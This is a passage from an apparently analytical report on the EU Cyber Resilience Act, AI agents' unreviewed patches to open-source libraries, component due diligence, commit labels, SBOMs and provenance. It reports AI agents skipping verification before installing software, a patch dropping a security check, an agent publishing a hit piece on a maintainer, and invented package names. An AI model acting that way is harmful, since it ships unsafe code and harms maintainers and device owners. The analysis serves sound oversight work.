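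Neither project had let a bot merge the agent's patch. matplotlib's ban gave a maintainer grounds to close the agent's pull request, but it didn't prevent the agent from opening one. If matplotlib had merged every patch that passed its tests, the change could have been in the library before Shambaugh saw it. A ban on agents would therefore do little for the foundation in the running example unless the foundation also changed its merge rule.

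### Whether projects are short of patches or reviewers

Maintainers who restrict agents mostly do so to protect their time. In a post quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described a surge of low-quality contributions that strained matplotlib volunteers' ability to review code. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* describes reviewers' and maintainers' time as a "scarce resource". LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025.

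LLVM calls a patch "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the patch is worth to the project. Agents can make extractive patches much more common because they reduce the effort of writing a patch to almost nothing without changing the effort of reviewing it.

Supporters of agents answer that projects have thousands of known bugs that nobody is fixing. On 30 June 2026, Ryu, a mathematics professor at UCLA, told SymPy's developers that he and his students had used OpenAI's Codex to look for errors in the library (*AI-assisted SymPy audit*, Ryu 2026). They had found many fairly simple errors, checked each by hand, and compared them with existing bug reports. They were willing to write fixes, and Ryu understood that open-source projects usually lack people to do this.

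SymPy had 4,690 open issues at the time, which seems to support Ryu. But Oscar Benjamin, a SymPy developer, replied that people were already opening more AI pull requests than reviewers could manage. Most patches from newcomers no longer got a single comment, and he skipped most of them himself. He thought Ryu's fixes could still be useful if they were easy to review, and he was happier to look at a patch that someone else had already reviewed or vouched for.

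SymPy, then, is short of reviewers, and another thousand patches would mostly make the queue longer. The evidence that AI patches are poor is weaker than maintainers sometimes suggest. *GSoC Discussion on how to handle PR generated by AI and spam* (2026) gives an attendee's account of a March 2026 meeting of about 85 people from Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects. According to the attendee, nobody there had yet received a good AI-generated pull request. In February the data-transfer project curl ended its bug bounty after reports came in at about eight times the normal rate. Manita and Amari put the share of valid reports at 0%, compared with over 15% historically. Both programmes attract the worst submissions because they offer money to people who may know little about the project.

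People who work on the code every day are more positive about AI tools. A participant in the thread that j-bowhay started wrote that the tools had recently become "mostly correct" on easy and medium tasks and could clearly raise productivity, although a human still had to verify everything. A later SciPy thread, *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, is more negative about newcomers who paste an issue into an agent and submit the result. It describes most of these patches as having almost no value and hurting maintainers' morale. Both accounts can be true, since an expert can tell when the agent is wrong.

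The most promising answer to the dispute is to make patches easier to check. Under the Linux kernel rules, an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to write a small program that triggers it. It must also write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. LLVM gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether compiler optimisations are correct. Reviewers can check this kind of evidence much faster than they can work through unfamiliar code.

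Auto-merge also eliminates the queue, but does so by removing the reviewer. In the example, the foundation's maintainers spent no time reviewing the agent's patch on day 0. The patch harmed device owners on day 60, and the storage company would have to deal with the consequences.

### A model policy for the foundation

The foundation doesn't need to ban agents. It needs a person behind each patch, better tests, and a narrower auto-merge setting. This policy would fit on one page:

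| Clause | What it would have changed in the example |
|---|---|
| **1. Responsibility.** A named person must read every patch before submission, sign it off and answer questions about it. People may use agents to write patches, but agents may not submit them on their own. | The developer would have had to read the patch or make a false statement. They might still have missed the flaw. |
| **2. Disclosure.** Contributors must say which AI tools they used and for what. No check depends on the answer. | Nothing on day 0. It would have helped the foundation find similar patches after day 60. |
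| **3. Merging.** Only changes to documentation and translations can merge automatically. A maintainer who didn't write the patch must approve everything else. | The patch would have waited for a maintainer, who would have had a chance to notice the missing check. |
| **4. Hostile tests.** Every code change must pass a set of malicious archives. A patch can't alter these tests without separate approval. | The tests would have blocked the patch before anyone spent time on it. |
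| **5. Reviewers' time.** New contributors may have one open pull request at a time. Maintainers may close a patch that its author can't explain. | Nothing directly, because there was only one patch. It makes clause 3 affordable. |
| **6. Vulnerabilities.** The foundation gives a private address for reports, encourages developers to report flaws voluntarily, and publishes what it learns. If a merge looks unsafe, maintainers reverse it first and investigate afterwards. | It would not have prevented the flaw, but users could have had a safe version sooner. |
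| **7. Control.** The board names one person who can change the merge settings. That person records each change with a reason and reviews the settings every year. | Somebody would have had to justify letting code that unpacks strangers' files merge unread. |

A foundation that can adopt only one clause should start with clause 4, which offers the most benefit for the least work. The malicious archives need to cover every format and setting that the library supports, because the agent's patch skipped the check only in some cases. A single archive might have passed through the older code, leaving the flaw undetected.

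Clause 3 takes the most time. If the library receives 20 code patches a month and each review takes 20 minutes, maintainers would spend almost seven hours a month on reviews. If they don't have that time, the foundation could require approval only for changes to the code that handles file names and paths, and merge other patches automatically if they pass the tests. It would then have to state this in its policy, so that companies using the library know which parts nobody has read.

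Clauses 6 and 7 do the most to meet Article 24. Clause 6 covers the handling and sharing of vulnerabilities, and clause 7 provides a record that an authority can verify. Clause 1 doesn't give the developer any duties under the CRA, since signing off a patch doesn't change their status as a contributor. But the developer would have told the foundation that they had read the patch, which could matter if anyone later tried to recover money from the developer.

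## Taking in open-source components that agents have changed

Article 13(5) of the CRA requires the storage company to check the library before building it into a device, whatever merge rules the foundation adopts. This duty matters most when the upstream project merges code that nobody has read.

### What Article 13(5) requires

Article 13(5) of the CRA, as reproduced by Springlex, requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that the components don't compromise the product's cybersecurity. The duty expressly includes open-source components that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer must therefore check a library even if it was free or its maintainer has no duties under the CRA.

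The storage company is responsible only for its device's compliance with the CRA, not for the library's separate compliance. *Who is responsible for CRA compliance of third-party or Open Source components* (2025), an FAQ from the open-source industry body OSADL, is easy to misread on this point because it describes such components as "also covered by the CRA". According to the European Commission's FAQ, the company doesn't have to make the library meet the CRA's product requirements before using it. The Commission's draft guidance adds that contributing code to a library doesn't make a manufacturer responsible for the library's compliance either.

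Recital 34 names four checks:

- whether the component's manufacturer has shown that it complies with the CRA, for example through the CE marking;
- whether the component regularly receives security updates;
- whether the European vulnerability database or another public database lists any flaws in it;
- whether it passes additional security tests.

A manufacturer should consider "one or more" of these checks, depending on the component's risk. The first is useless for the foundation's library, because recital 19 bars stewards from using the CE marking. The library would probably have passed the next two, because a project that merges agents' patches within minutes can have an excellent update history, and no database lists a flaw that nobody has found. Only the fourth had much chance of catching the missing file-name check.

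The Commission's FAQ suggests further checks, such as reviewing the component's SBOM, finding out how long its maintainers will support it, and assessing its manufacturer's security posture. It also suggests isolating highly critical components from the rest of the product. The FAQ is more lenient than the recital on known flaws, since it allows a manufacturer to use a component with a listed vulnerability if it designs the product so that the vulnerability does no harm.

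The draft guidance links due diligence to the risk assessment. The manufacturer first works out what the product needs from the component, then verifies that the component provides it, using documentation or, where appropriate, functional tests. The storage company needs a library that never writes a file outside the chosen folder. Few free libraries come with documents that prove such a specific property, so the company would have to test for it.

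### A procedure for taking in a component

The CRA doesn't prescribe an order for these checks. The table below sets out a procedure for a low-risk component, a library that formats dates on the device's settings page, and for the high-risk unpacking library. The last column shows which points come from the official texts and which are inferred.

| Step | Date library | Unpacking library | Basis |
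|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Choose** | Confirm that it suits the purpose and still has a maintainer | Also write down what the device needs from it, and compare alternatives | FAQ and draft guidance; comparing alternatives is inference |
| **2. Examine maintenance and merging** | Look at the dates of recent updates | Also read the project's merge policy and a sample of recent merges | Recital 34 for updates; inference for merging |
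| **3. Check known vulnerabilities** | Search a database automatically at every build | Also have a person assess each match | Recital 34; the frequency and the person are inference |
| **4. Test** | Run the product's ordinary tests | Add hostile archives and fuzz testing, which feeds the library large numbers of malformed files; isolate the library | Recital 34 and FAQ |
| **5. Fix the version** | Record the exact release and its hash, a fingerprint computed from its files | Do the same for every component that the library itself uses | Inference |
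| **6. Watch for updates** | Let updates merge after the tests pass | Send alerts to a named person, and examine the code changes before each update | Duty to handle vulnerabilities; the method is inference |

The date library might take ten minutes and the unpacking library two days, plus an hour or so for each update. A component's size is a poor guide to its risk. CEN's draft standard defines risk by the likelihood of an incident and the damage it would cause, and a tiny library that reads untrusted files can score high on both. The draft also includes a clause on managing third-party components and a template for security agreements with suppliers. Such an agreement makes sense for a paid component, but a foundation that gives its library away has little reason to sign one.

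Step 5 prevents the build tools from fetching whatever version is newest. Without it, the company could test one version and ship another.

The company's duty to repeat the procedure for updates is less clear, but the safer reading is that each new version is a new integration, although the company can limit its checks to what has changed. A manufacturer could argue that one careful check at the start is enough, because Article 13(5) applies "when integrating" a component and recital 34 mentions the design and development phase. This argument is weak, because the first check never covered the new version's code and the risk assessment under Article 13(2) extends to maintenance.

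### Whether the company must ask how a project merges code

Neither Article 13(5) nor recital 34 requires a manufacturer to find out whether a project merges agents' code unattended. The closest official suggestion, about a component manufacturer's security posture, is an optional example in the non-binding FAQ. For the date library, the company can reasonably skip this check.

The company should ask whether anyone reads the unpacking library's code before release, because the answer affects the library's risk and therefore the level of due diligence required. If the repository is public, the company can gather evidence with little effort by reading the contribution policy and checking who approved each of 20 recent merges and how quickly. Even if all 20 had a real review, as many as one merge in seven could still be unattended. But if 15 of the 20 were merged within three minutes and without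 an approver, the company should treat the library as a higher risk.

The company should ask whether anyone read the code, rather than whether an agent wrote it. Contributors often don't disclose their use of AI, and a patch written by a person can be just as dangerous if nobody else has read it.

A company that learns nobody reads changes to a high-risk library should record this under Article 13(7) and explain what it did in response, so it might prefer not to find out. But deliberate ignorance would be a poor defence if the company could have discovered the practice by spending half an hour looking through a public repository.

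Learning of unattended merges doesn't oblige the company to drop the library. An alternative may have the same merge rule and worse tests. A sensible response would be to:

- examine the changes to security-sensitive files in each new release;
- add tests for what the product needs, and offer them to the project;
- isolate the library so that a flaw does less damage;
- ask the project to require approval for its riskiest files, perhaps offering a reviewer's time.

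If the company can't do enough of this to control the risk, it should replace the library. It could also maintain its own copy, but then it would have to find and fix flaws without relying on the foundation. The separate duty to report flaws to a component's maintainer doesn't apply yet, because an unattended merge isn't itself a vulnerability.

### When the company's own agent accepts the update

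The CRA has no special rule for automatic dependency updates, in which a bot or agent detects a new version of a component and merges it. Since the bot or agent acts for the manufacturer, the manufacturer should be treated as having integrated the new version itself. The manufacturer can automate its due diligence, but a bot or agent can merge a new version without checking it.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, measured how often assistants look at the evidence that comes with software. Shan registered the method and analysis plan before the first trial, then made nine copies of each of six research-software projects. One copy was unchanged. Five added an SBOM, a signed release, a signed record of how the software was built, a list of the project's official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or build record from the wrong issuer, and one reproduced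 contradictions in the project's own information.

Three models tried to install each copy, with and without an approval step. Shan scored their actions from computer logs rather than from the models' own reports.

| Trials | Assistant opened the evidence before deciding whether to install |
|---|---|
| All registered trials | 9 of 1,920 (0.5%) |
| Copies with added evidence | 8 of 1,344 (0.6%) |
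| Unchanged copies | 0 of 384 |
| Copies with contradictory information | 1 of 192 (0.5%) |

No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or build record, so none could have detected the wrong issuer. Adding evidence had no measurable effect in the registered test (p = 0.50).

The overall rate slightly understates how often current tools open evidence, because 1,200 of the trials used a small model that ran on consumer hardware and took about two turns per trial. All nine trials in which a model opened evidence came from Claude Sonnet 5, which did so in 2.5% of its 360 trials. More capable models did no better in a smaller supplement. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened something once in 72. The approval step didn't help either, but a script approved every request, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done.

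The assistants installed a local copy without network access, which differs from a routine update from a package registry. Shan also used one fixed prompt for each set-up, so the results don't show how well agents verify software when told to. Based on these results, a company still shouldn't expect an agent to verify software unasked. Shan recommends building verification into the program that runs the agent. The storage company could make that program refuse any release whose signature or hash doesn't match.

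Even perfect verification would not have stopped the update in our example. The foundation did publish the release, so a signature on it would have been valid. Signatures protect against fake or altered releases, but a genuine release can still contain a flaw. An earlier study by Bagmar and Saraf, which Shan cites, tested seven models with four programs for running them, and no combination detected a vulnerable version of a package. The database search in step 3 should therefore also run automatically, whatever the agent decides.

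An agent should also stop when an update brings in new components, so that a person can decide whether the update is a substantial modification. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a security update may be one under the final guidance if it materially changes the product's dependency structure in a way the risk assessment didn't foresee.

### Fast fixes and fresh flaws

A company that delays updates may avoid importing new flaws, but it leaves known flaws in its product for longer. How long it should wait depends on what the update is for.

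Annex I requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. It has no similar rule for updates that only make a component faster or add features, so the company can wait, say, 14 days before taking an ordinary release, in case somebody else finds a problem first.

How much waiting helps depends on how quickly people find flaws. In the earlier estimate, an update containing 40 unattended patches had about a 45% chance of including at least one flaw that the project's checks had missed. If people find 10% of such flaws within 14 days, waiting that long reduces the chance to about 42%. If they find half, it falls to 26%. These discovery rates are invented, but the lower one may be more realistic because accidental flaws can easily go unnoticed for months. Waiting probably works better against a hijacked release, because the real maintainers have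 a reason to notice it quickly.

A fixed waiting period for security fixes is hard to defend. Under the draft guidance, an exploitable vulnerability counts as known once a major public database lists it. The ban on selling products with such vulnerabilities applies to each device individually, even if the model has been on sale for a year. The draft allows a company limited time to confirm that a report is true and affects the product, but the company can't keep shipping vulnerable devices just because its update bot always waits two weeks.

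Security fixes can introduce flaws too, as 1Password's tests of AI-written repairs showed. The draft says that manufacturers may deal with a vulnerability in another suitable way instead of accepting the maintainer's fix. The company could switch off unpacking for a few days, or copy the repair into the version it already uses without the other 39 patches.

A workable rule would be:

- **Ordinary release:** wait 14 days, then run the full procedure for that component.
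- **Fix for a flaw that can't affect the product:** treat it as an ordinary release, after a person records why the flaw doesn't matter.
- **Fix for a flaw that attackers could use:** start the same day, run the security tests, and take only the repair if possible. If this takes too long, disable the affected function.

Maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without labelling the release as a security update. An agent should therefore examine every release on the day it appears, even if the company waits to install it.

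### Judging the storage company's update

The storage company probably breached Article 13(5). Its agent accepted a new version of a high-risk component because the company's tests passed, but those tests didn't cover the main function the device needed from that component. There is no sign that anyone examined the changes or knew that the foundation merged code unattended.

The company's best defence is that recital 34 calls for only "one or more" checks. Before day 60, a database search would have found nothing, and the library received regular updates. But the company would have to show that it made these checks. They would also be weak for software that opens strangers' files, though much more convincing for the date library.

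A 14-day wait would have been lawful, because the foundation presented the release as a speed improvement. But the wait would have made little difference unless somebody had found the flaw in those two weeks.

Suppose the company had examined the changes, isolated the library and tested the update with hostile archives, but the flaw appeared only with an obscure format that its tests reasonably left out. The company would probably have met Article 13(5) despite shipping the flaw. It would still have had to show that the device as a whole was secure enough, and to repair the flaw once it learned of it.

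## Recording which code an agent wrote

After day 60, the storage company will want to know which change removed the file-name check, whether an agent wrote it, and whether anybody read it before the merge. The CRA doesn't require anyone to record that an AI wrote code, so the answers depend on records that people and tools made for other reasons.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
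|---|---|---|
| Commit label: a line in the message saved with a code change | A person, or a tool's default setting, declared that AI was involved | That the declaration is true, or that unlabelled code is human work |
| Signed provenance: a tamper-evident record of where code came from and how it became a release | Which account or system made, approved or built something | That the code is safe, or that the approver read it |
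| SBOM: a list of components | Which components and versions its maker found in the product | Who wrote any line of a component |

### Commit labels

A commit message can end with short lines called trailers, and projects use several of them for AI work. According to Manita and Amari, Apache introduced "Generated-by" as a voluntary label in June 2023, and OpenInfra made it mandatory in 2025 and added "Assisted-by" for lighter help. "Co-authored-by" is an older trailer that credits a second human author, and many coding tools now put their own names in it.

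Whether a label appears often depends on a setting. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* that OpenAI's Codex adds itself as co-author by default, but a user can replace the line with any other text or remove it by leaving the setting empty. VelvetShark, a personal blog, describes a single Claude Code setting that removes the co-author line, the note in the pull request and the link to the agent's session, although older commits keep their labels. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a human wrote the code.

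A label can also credit AI for code that a person wrote alone. In March 2026 Microsoft gave its code editor VS Code a feature that names Copilot as co-author when AI helped with a commit. The feature was off by default until 16 April, when a Microsoft employee merged a change that turned it on for everyone, without a release note. The editor then began to credit Copilot for commits that people had written without AI. It's FOSS reports that Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* points out that the editor added the co-author line after the developer had last looked at the commit message. A Copilot label from those weeks therefore needs other evidence to support it.

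People also disagree about how much a label should contain. Until July 2026, the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label had to name the agent and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected that this gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the information was for. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, because most people outside the core group of contributors ignore it. Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", the form the kernel guidance now uses.

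The longer label has one good use. If a particular model turns out to omit safety checks, a project that recorded model versions can search for that model's patches, whereas a search for "LLM" returns every patch with AI help. But this only works if contributors fill in the label honestly, and Brauner has doubts about that, which match SymPy's experience.

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by Copilot's cloud agent now includes a link to the log of the session that produced it. An investigator could use the log to find out what the developer asked for and why the agent made the change. Copilot is listed as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, the reverse of Codex's default, so a search for AI tools only among co-authors will miss these commits.

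### Signed records of changes and builds

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file or commit, and that nobody has altered it since. Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, the agent could not contribute to repositories that accept only signed commits.

The agent's signature is good evidence that the agent made the commit, but a developer's signature is much weaker evidence that a human wrote the code, because a developer can sign an agent's code with their own key.

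Signatures on commits don't cover how a project later turns its source code into a release. For that, many projects use in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it, such as which system built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels that uses such statements. It recommends, but doesn't require, its own build provenance format, which records the build system, source code and instructions that produced a file.

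SLSA version 1.2 also has levels for source code, which are more relevant to merging:

- Level 2 concerns the history of changes and their provenance.
- Level 3 adds strong evidence of the technical controls that applied when a branch changed.
- Level 4 requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch.

SLSA's *Source* requirements define a "trusted person" as a human and treat "trusted robot" as a separate term. A second agent's review therefore doesn't count towards Level 4, and the foundation's merge on day 0 could not have met that level. The foundation might still have reached Level 3, with an accurate, signed record that tests were its only control.

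Level 4 is mainly a defence against one person changing the software alone. It works less well against careless reviews.

According to GitHub, as of April 2026 Copilot's cloud agent couldn't approve or merge pull requests, and the person who asked it for a pull request couldn't approve that one either. In a repository that requires approvals, the merge record should therefore name a human other than the one who gave the agent its task. These limits apply only to Copilot's cloud agent, so they would not have stopped the foundation's own bot from merging a patch from someone else's agent.

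### What the law requires in an SBOM

Annex I, Part II of the CRA requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components the product uses directly. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) explains that the SBOM is part of the technical documentation and that an authority can ask for it with a reasoned request, but that manufacturers have no general duty to publish it.

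A minimal SBOM lists only the components that a product uses directly. The storage device's firmware uses the foundation's library directly, so the SBOM must include it. If the firmware instead used a backup program that contained the library, a minimal SBOM would list the backup program but not the library, and a search for the library on day 60 would find nothing.

The CRA doesn't prescribe an SBOM format. Trent describes BSI TR-03183, a technical guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency, as the practical reference for now. It points manufacturers to recent versions of CycloneDX or SPDX, the two main formats, and lists fields such as supplier, version, hash, licence and the relationships between components.

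In the United States, SBOMs are usually required only by contract, and medical devices are the main exception. Under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company seeking authorisation for a device with software that can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The law does not cover home storage devices.

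For other products, US buyers often refer to a list of minimum SBOM elements that the Department of Commerce published in 2021. It has seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM data, and a timestamp. The "author" is whoever compiled the SBOM, not whoever wrote the code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later took over this work and proposed adding fields such as a hash, a licence and the name of the tool that generated the SBOM. A contract should state which version it means, and a buyer who wants the newer fields should first check whether CISA has finalised them.

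| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, Annex I, Part II | Manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU | Law; applies from 11 December 2027 |
| Section 524B | Companies seeking US authorisation for internet-capable medical devices | Law; in force since March 2023 |
| Minimum elements | Nobody directly, but a contract can require them | Guidance from July 2021; CISA published a draft update in August 2025 |

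### Why an SBOM would not reveal the patch

Suppose the foundation's library is called libunpack and the agent's patch is in release 4.2.0. The table compares the storage company's SBOM entry for that release with the foundation's build provenance. The field names come from CycloneDX and SLSA, and the values are invented.

| Information | SBOM entry | Build provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Software | `name`: libunpack | `subject.name`: libunpack-4.2.0.tar.gz |
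| Version | `version`: 4.2.0 | `externalParameters`: tag v4.2.0 |
| Hash | `hashes`: SHA-256, 9f2c…e1 | `subject.digest`: SHA-256, 9f2c…e1 |
| Organisation or system | `supplier`: the foundation | `builder.id`: the foundation's build service |
| Source code | No entry | `resolvedDependencies`: commit 7b1e04c |
| Time of build | No entry | `finishedOn`: 6 March 2028 |
| Author of the unpacking code | No entry | No entry |
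| Person who reviewed it | No entry | No entry |

On day 60, the company can search the SBOM for libunpack 4.2.0 and find every product that contains the flaw. But the SBOM would be the same, apart from the hash, if the foundation had released version 4.2.0 without the agent's patch.

The provenance also includes the commit, 7b1e04c. That commit identifies the whole source code at the time of the release, so it may not be the agent's patch. An investigator would have to compare the code with the previous release, find where the check disappeared, and look up the pull request that removed it. Only that pull request would show the name of the bot that merged the patch and, if the developer's agent left one, a label.

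Agents can also add code that never appears in an SBOM. Trent describes agents that copy a vulnerable function from an older library and rewrite it slightly. Most SBOM tools look for packages that a project declares or that they can recognise in the finished software, so they list neither the old library nor its flaw. Trent recommends generating the SBOM from the finished build. This helps find packages that the source files don't mention, but he acknowledges that it doesn't catch a rewritten function.

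An agent can also add a component that should not be there. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for an agent to install it. The package would then appear in the SBOM like any other component. Trent cites research in which models invented an average of 19.7% of package names, but those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

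### Proposals to record AI authorship

Trent mentions that some teams are exploring "AI-BOMs", a term that can cause confusion. SPDX and CycloneDX can already describe an AI model that is part of a product, but that is different from recording that an AI *wrote* part of the product. CycloneDX has an optional section for a component's commits and their authors, so a supplier could name an agent there without waiting for a new format.

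The best argument for putting authorship in the SBOM is that customers can't look at the history of closed-source components, and the SBOM may be the only record they receive. Customers also have tools that read SBOMs, so if a model turned out to write unsafe code, a manufacturer could search all its products at once for code by that model.

The case for recording AI authorship in a software bill of materials (SBOM) is much weaker for open-source components. An SBOM describes a component as a whole. If 180 of a library's 6,000 commits have an AI label, a statement that the library "contains AI-written code" would be true but wouldn't help anyone find the risky code. Before long, nearly every component would carry the same statement. Listing all 180 commits would be more precise, but it would mostly duplicate what is already in the repository, including any false labels and omissions. If buyers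 treated the statement as a warning, suppliers would have a reason to turn the labels off.

Alternatively, a project can keep a separate record of which code an agent wrote. Apache's 2023 guidance suggested that release tools could one day collect "Generated-by" labels in a machine-readable file called Tooling-Provenance. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005*, a design document from one software project, goes further by having a small program add dedicated AI trailers to each commit, which the build then copies into the signed SLSA provenance.

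The design gives each label a weight according to how the program learned about the AI:

- 1.00 if the coding tool itself reported it;
- 0.50 if a person declared that they had pasted code from a chatbot;
- 0.25 if the program only detected signs of pasting.

These weights are for statistics about groups of commits, so a weight of 0.25 doesn't mean there is a 25% chance that an AI wrote the code. Only agents that run on their own in GitHub's automation service with the right permission get cryptographic proof of their identity, through a short-lived certificate and a public log. For everything else, the signature on the provenance proves only that the build copied the label, which may have been wrong from the start. If the program fails to add a label, it still lets the commit through, so some labels will be missing.

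Attested Delivery makes a convincing case for a dedicated commit trailer, because "Co-authored-by" mixes credit for people with a record of tools. It preferred the kernel's label, which gave the agent and model version, but the kernel dropped that format in July 2026.

A record separate from the SBOM is better for the foundation. The hash in the SBOM already links to the provenance, which links to the commits, so the SBOM can remain a list of components. The foundation should also record who reviewed each patch, because the storage company could learn more about the risk from that than from the name of a model.

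### Tracing a real vulnerability

CVE-2026-33890 is one of the vulnerabilities that Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar links to an AI tool. It affected MyTube, a program that people run on their own server to download and play online videos. Anyone who could reach the server could register a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, without logging in. MyTube then gave whoever signed in with that passkey full administrator rights.

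The trace has four steps:

1. **Advisory.** OSV's *CVE-2026-33890* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes the flaw, rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10 and names version 1.8.71 as the first safe one.
2. **Fixing commit.** NVD's *CVE-2026-33890 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database, links to the repair, commit d6c1275.
3. **Introducing commit.** OSV's entry gives this as unknown and treats all earlier versions as affected. The Radar searches for it with git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file.
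4. **Tool label.** The Radar looks for an AI tool's signature on that commit, and its dashboard lists Claude Code for this flaw.

Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is the hardest part. When the flaw is a missing check, the fix may only add new lines, and git blame can't show who last changed a line that didn't exist. Somebody has to decide which of the surrounding lines should have been committed with the check. The missing login requirement in MyTube could raise this problem, as could the missing file-name check in our example.

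AI models make this judgement for the Radar. Georgia Tech SSLab describes an agent that can make up to 50 tool calls to investigate a repository's history. For MyTube, the dashboard lists GPT-5.4 as the model that verified the result, while the Vibe Security Radar methodology page lists a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A lawyer or authority relying on the result should therefore repeat the trace and keep the commits instead of citing the dashboard.

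The "Verified By" column on Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard names the model that confirmed the link between the commit and the flaw after the flaw became known, not a person who reviewed the commit before the merge. Entries in vulnerability databases don't normally cover human review either. These records are evidence that an AI tool left a trace on a commit and that an AI model judged this commit to have introduced the flaw. They don't show how much of the commit Claude Code wrote or whether the developer read it.

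A flaw at the data company Snowflake has no CVE number, but its history is more fully recorded, and it shows how a label can mislead. In June 2026 an AI agent run by the security company Wiz found that anyone could run commands in one of Snowflake's public repositories by opening an issue with a specially written title. Wiz (2026) traced the unsafe code to commit 094038e, which reached the main branch on 18 June as part of commit 4a1b8ce. Snowflake fixed it five days later in commit 1dc7766.

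Commit 4a1b8ce named Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that suggests repairs, as a co-author. Wiz at first concluded that an AI had written the Snowflake flaw. But 4a1b8ce was a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can carry over all their co-authors. According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026), Copilot had changed a different file, and GitHub's history attributes the unsafe commit to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post the same day and now says it is unclear whether AI helped with the change. Its chief technology officer, Luttwak, told ITPro that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough" (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*).

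The Radar separates squash merges into their original commits, so it should usually avoid this mistake. Projects that squash pull requests should keep the original commits for the same reason.

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether an AI reviewed the unsafe lines. In its corrected post, Wiz says Copilot checked the change and missed the flaw, but GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. Both accounts might be true, contrary to The Next Web's conclusion, because Luttwak's later explanation refers to a scan by GitHub Advanced Security, which GitHub may not count as a review by Copilot Autofix. GitHub owns the logs that could settle the disagreement.

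In the running example, the repository's history would be clearer about review. If it shows that a bot merged the patch a few minutes after the agent opened the pull request, with no approval or comment from a person, that is strong evidence that nobody at the foundation read the patch. The history couldn't show whether the developer had looked at the patch before the agent submitted it, so the foundation would have to ask the developer or get the agent's session log.

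## Signing statements about how the software was made

Merge logs and build records also determine which statements the storage company can truthfully sign. To sell its device in the EU, the company must declare that the device meets the CRA's requirements. A US government agency that wants to buy the device may ask for a signed statement about how the company develops software. Eddie Knight, writing for OpenSSF (2026), compares such statements to someone claiming to be married. The claim is more credible with a marriage certificate, and more credible still if others can look up the certificate in a database. A software company's logs serve the same purpose as that database, because others can check the company's statement against them.

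### The EU declaration of conformity

Under Article 28 of the CRA, a manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity stating that it has shown the product meets the applicable requirements in Annex I. The declaration identifies the product and the manufacturer, lists any standards the manufacturer relied on, and ends with the signatory's name, job title and signature on behalf of the company. By drawing it up, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance. It then puts the CE marking on the product. According to the definition on cyberresilienceact.eu, the marking covers both the product and "the processes put in place by the manufacturer", which here mainly means how it handles vulnerabilities.

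For most products, the manufacturer itself carries out the assessment that supports the declaration. Stricter procedures apply to the more sensitive products in Annex III, such as operating systems and routers. The storage device runs an operating system, but under Article 7, a device isn't subject to those procedures just because it contains a listed product. The company can therefore probably sign without an outsider examining its merge rule. At the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), participants suggested that some manufacturers in this position might want an outside assessment anyway.

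The declaration doesn't cover who reads the code, so unattended merging doesn't make it false, but it does make it harder for the signer to know whether it is true. In our example, neither the risk assessment nor the tests covered hostile archives, so the device's security was arguably not appropriate to the risks, and to that extent the declaration was wrong from the start.

A declaration can also become outdated, and the manufacturer must update it as appropriate. If a company's agents merge 1,000 patches a year, the firmware it sells in December may be very different from the version somebody signed for in January. A careful signer would want to see the security test results for each release and be told about any change to the merge rule.

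### Attestations for open-source software

The foundation can't use the CE marking because it is a steward, but Article 25 of the CRA may eventually give it a substitute. The article lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for assessing whether open-source software meets all or some of the CRA's requirements, to help manufacturers with their due diligence (European Union, *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software*, 2024). *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, a talk at the developer conference FOSDEM, describes the idea as an open-source analogue to CE marking and points out that hundreds of thousands of widely used packages have no steward.

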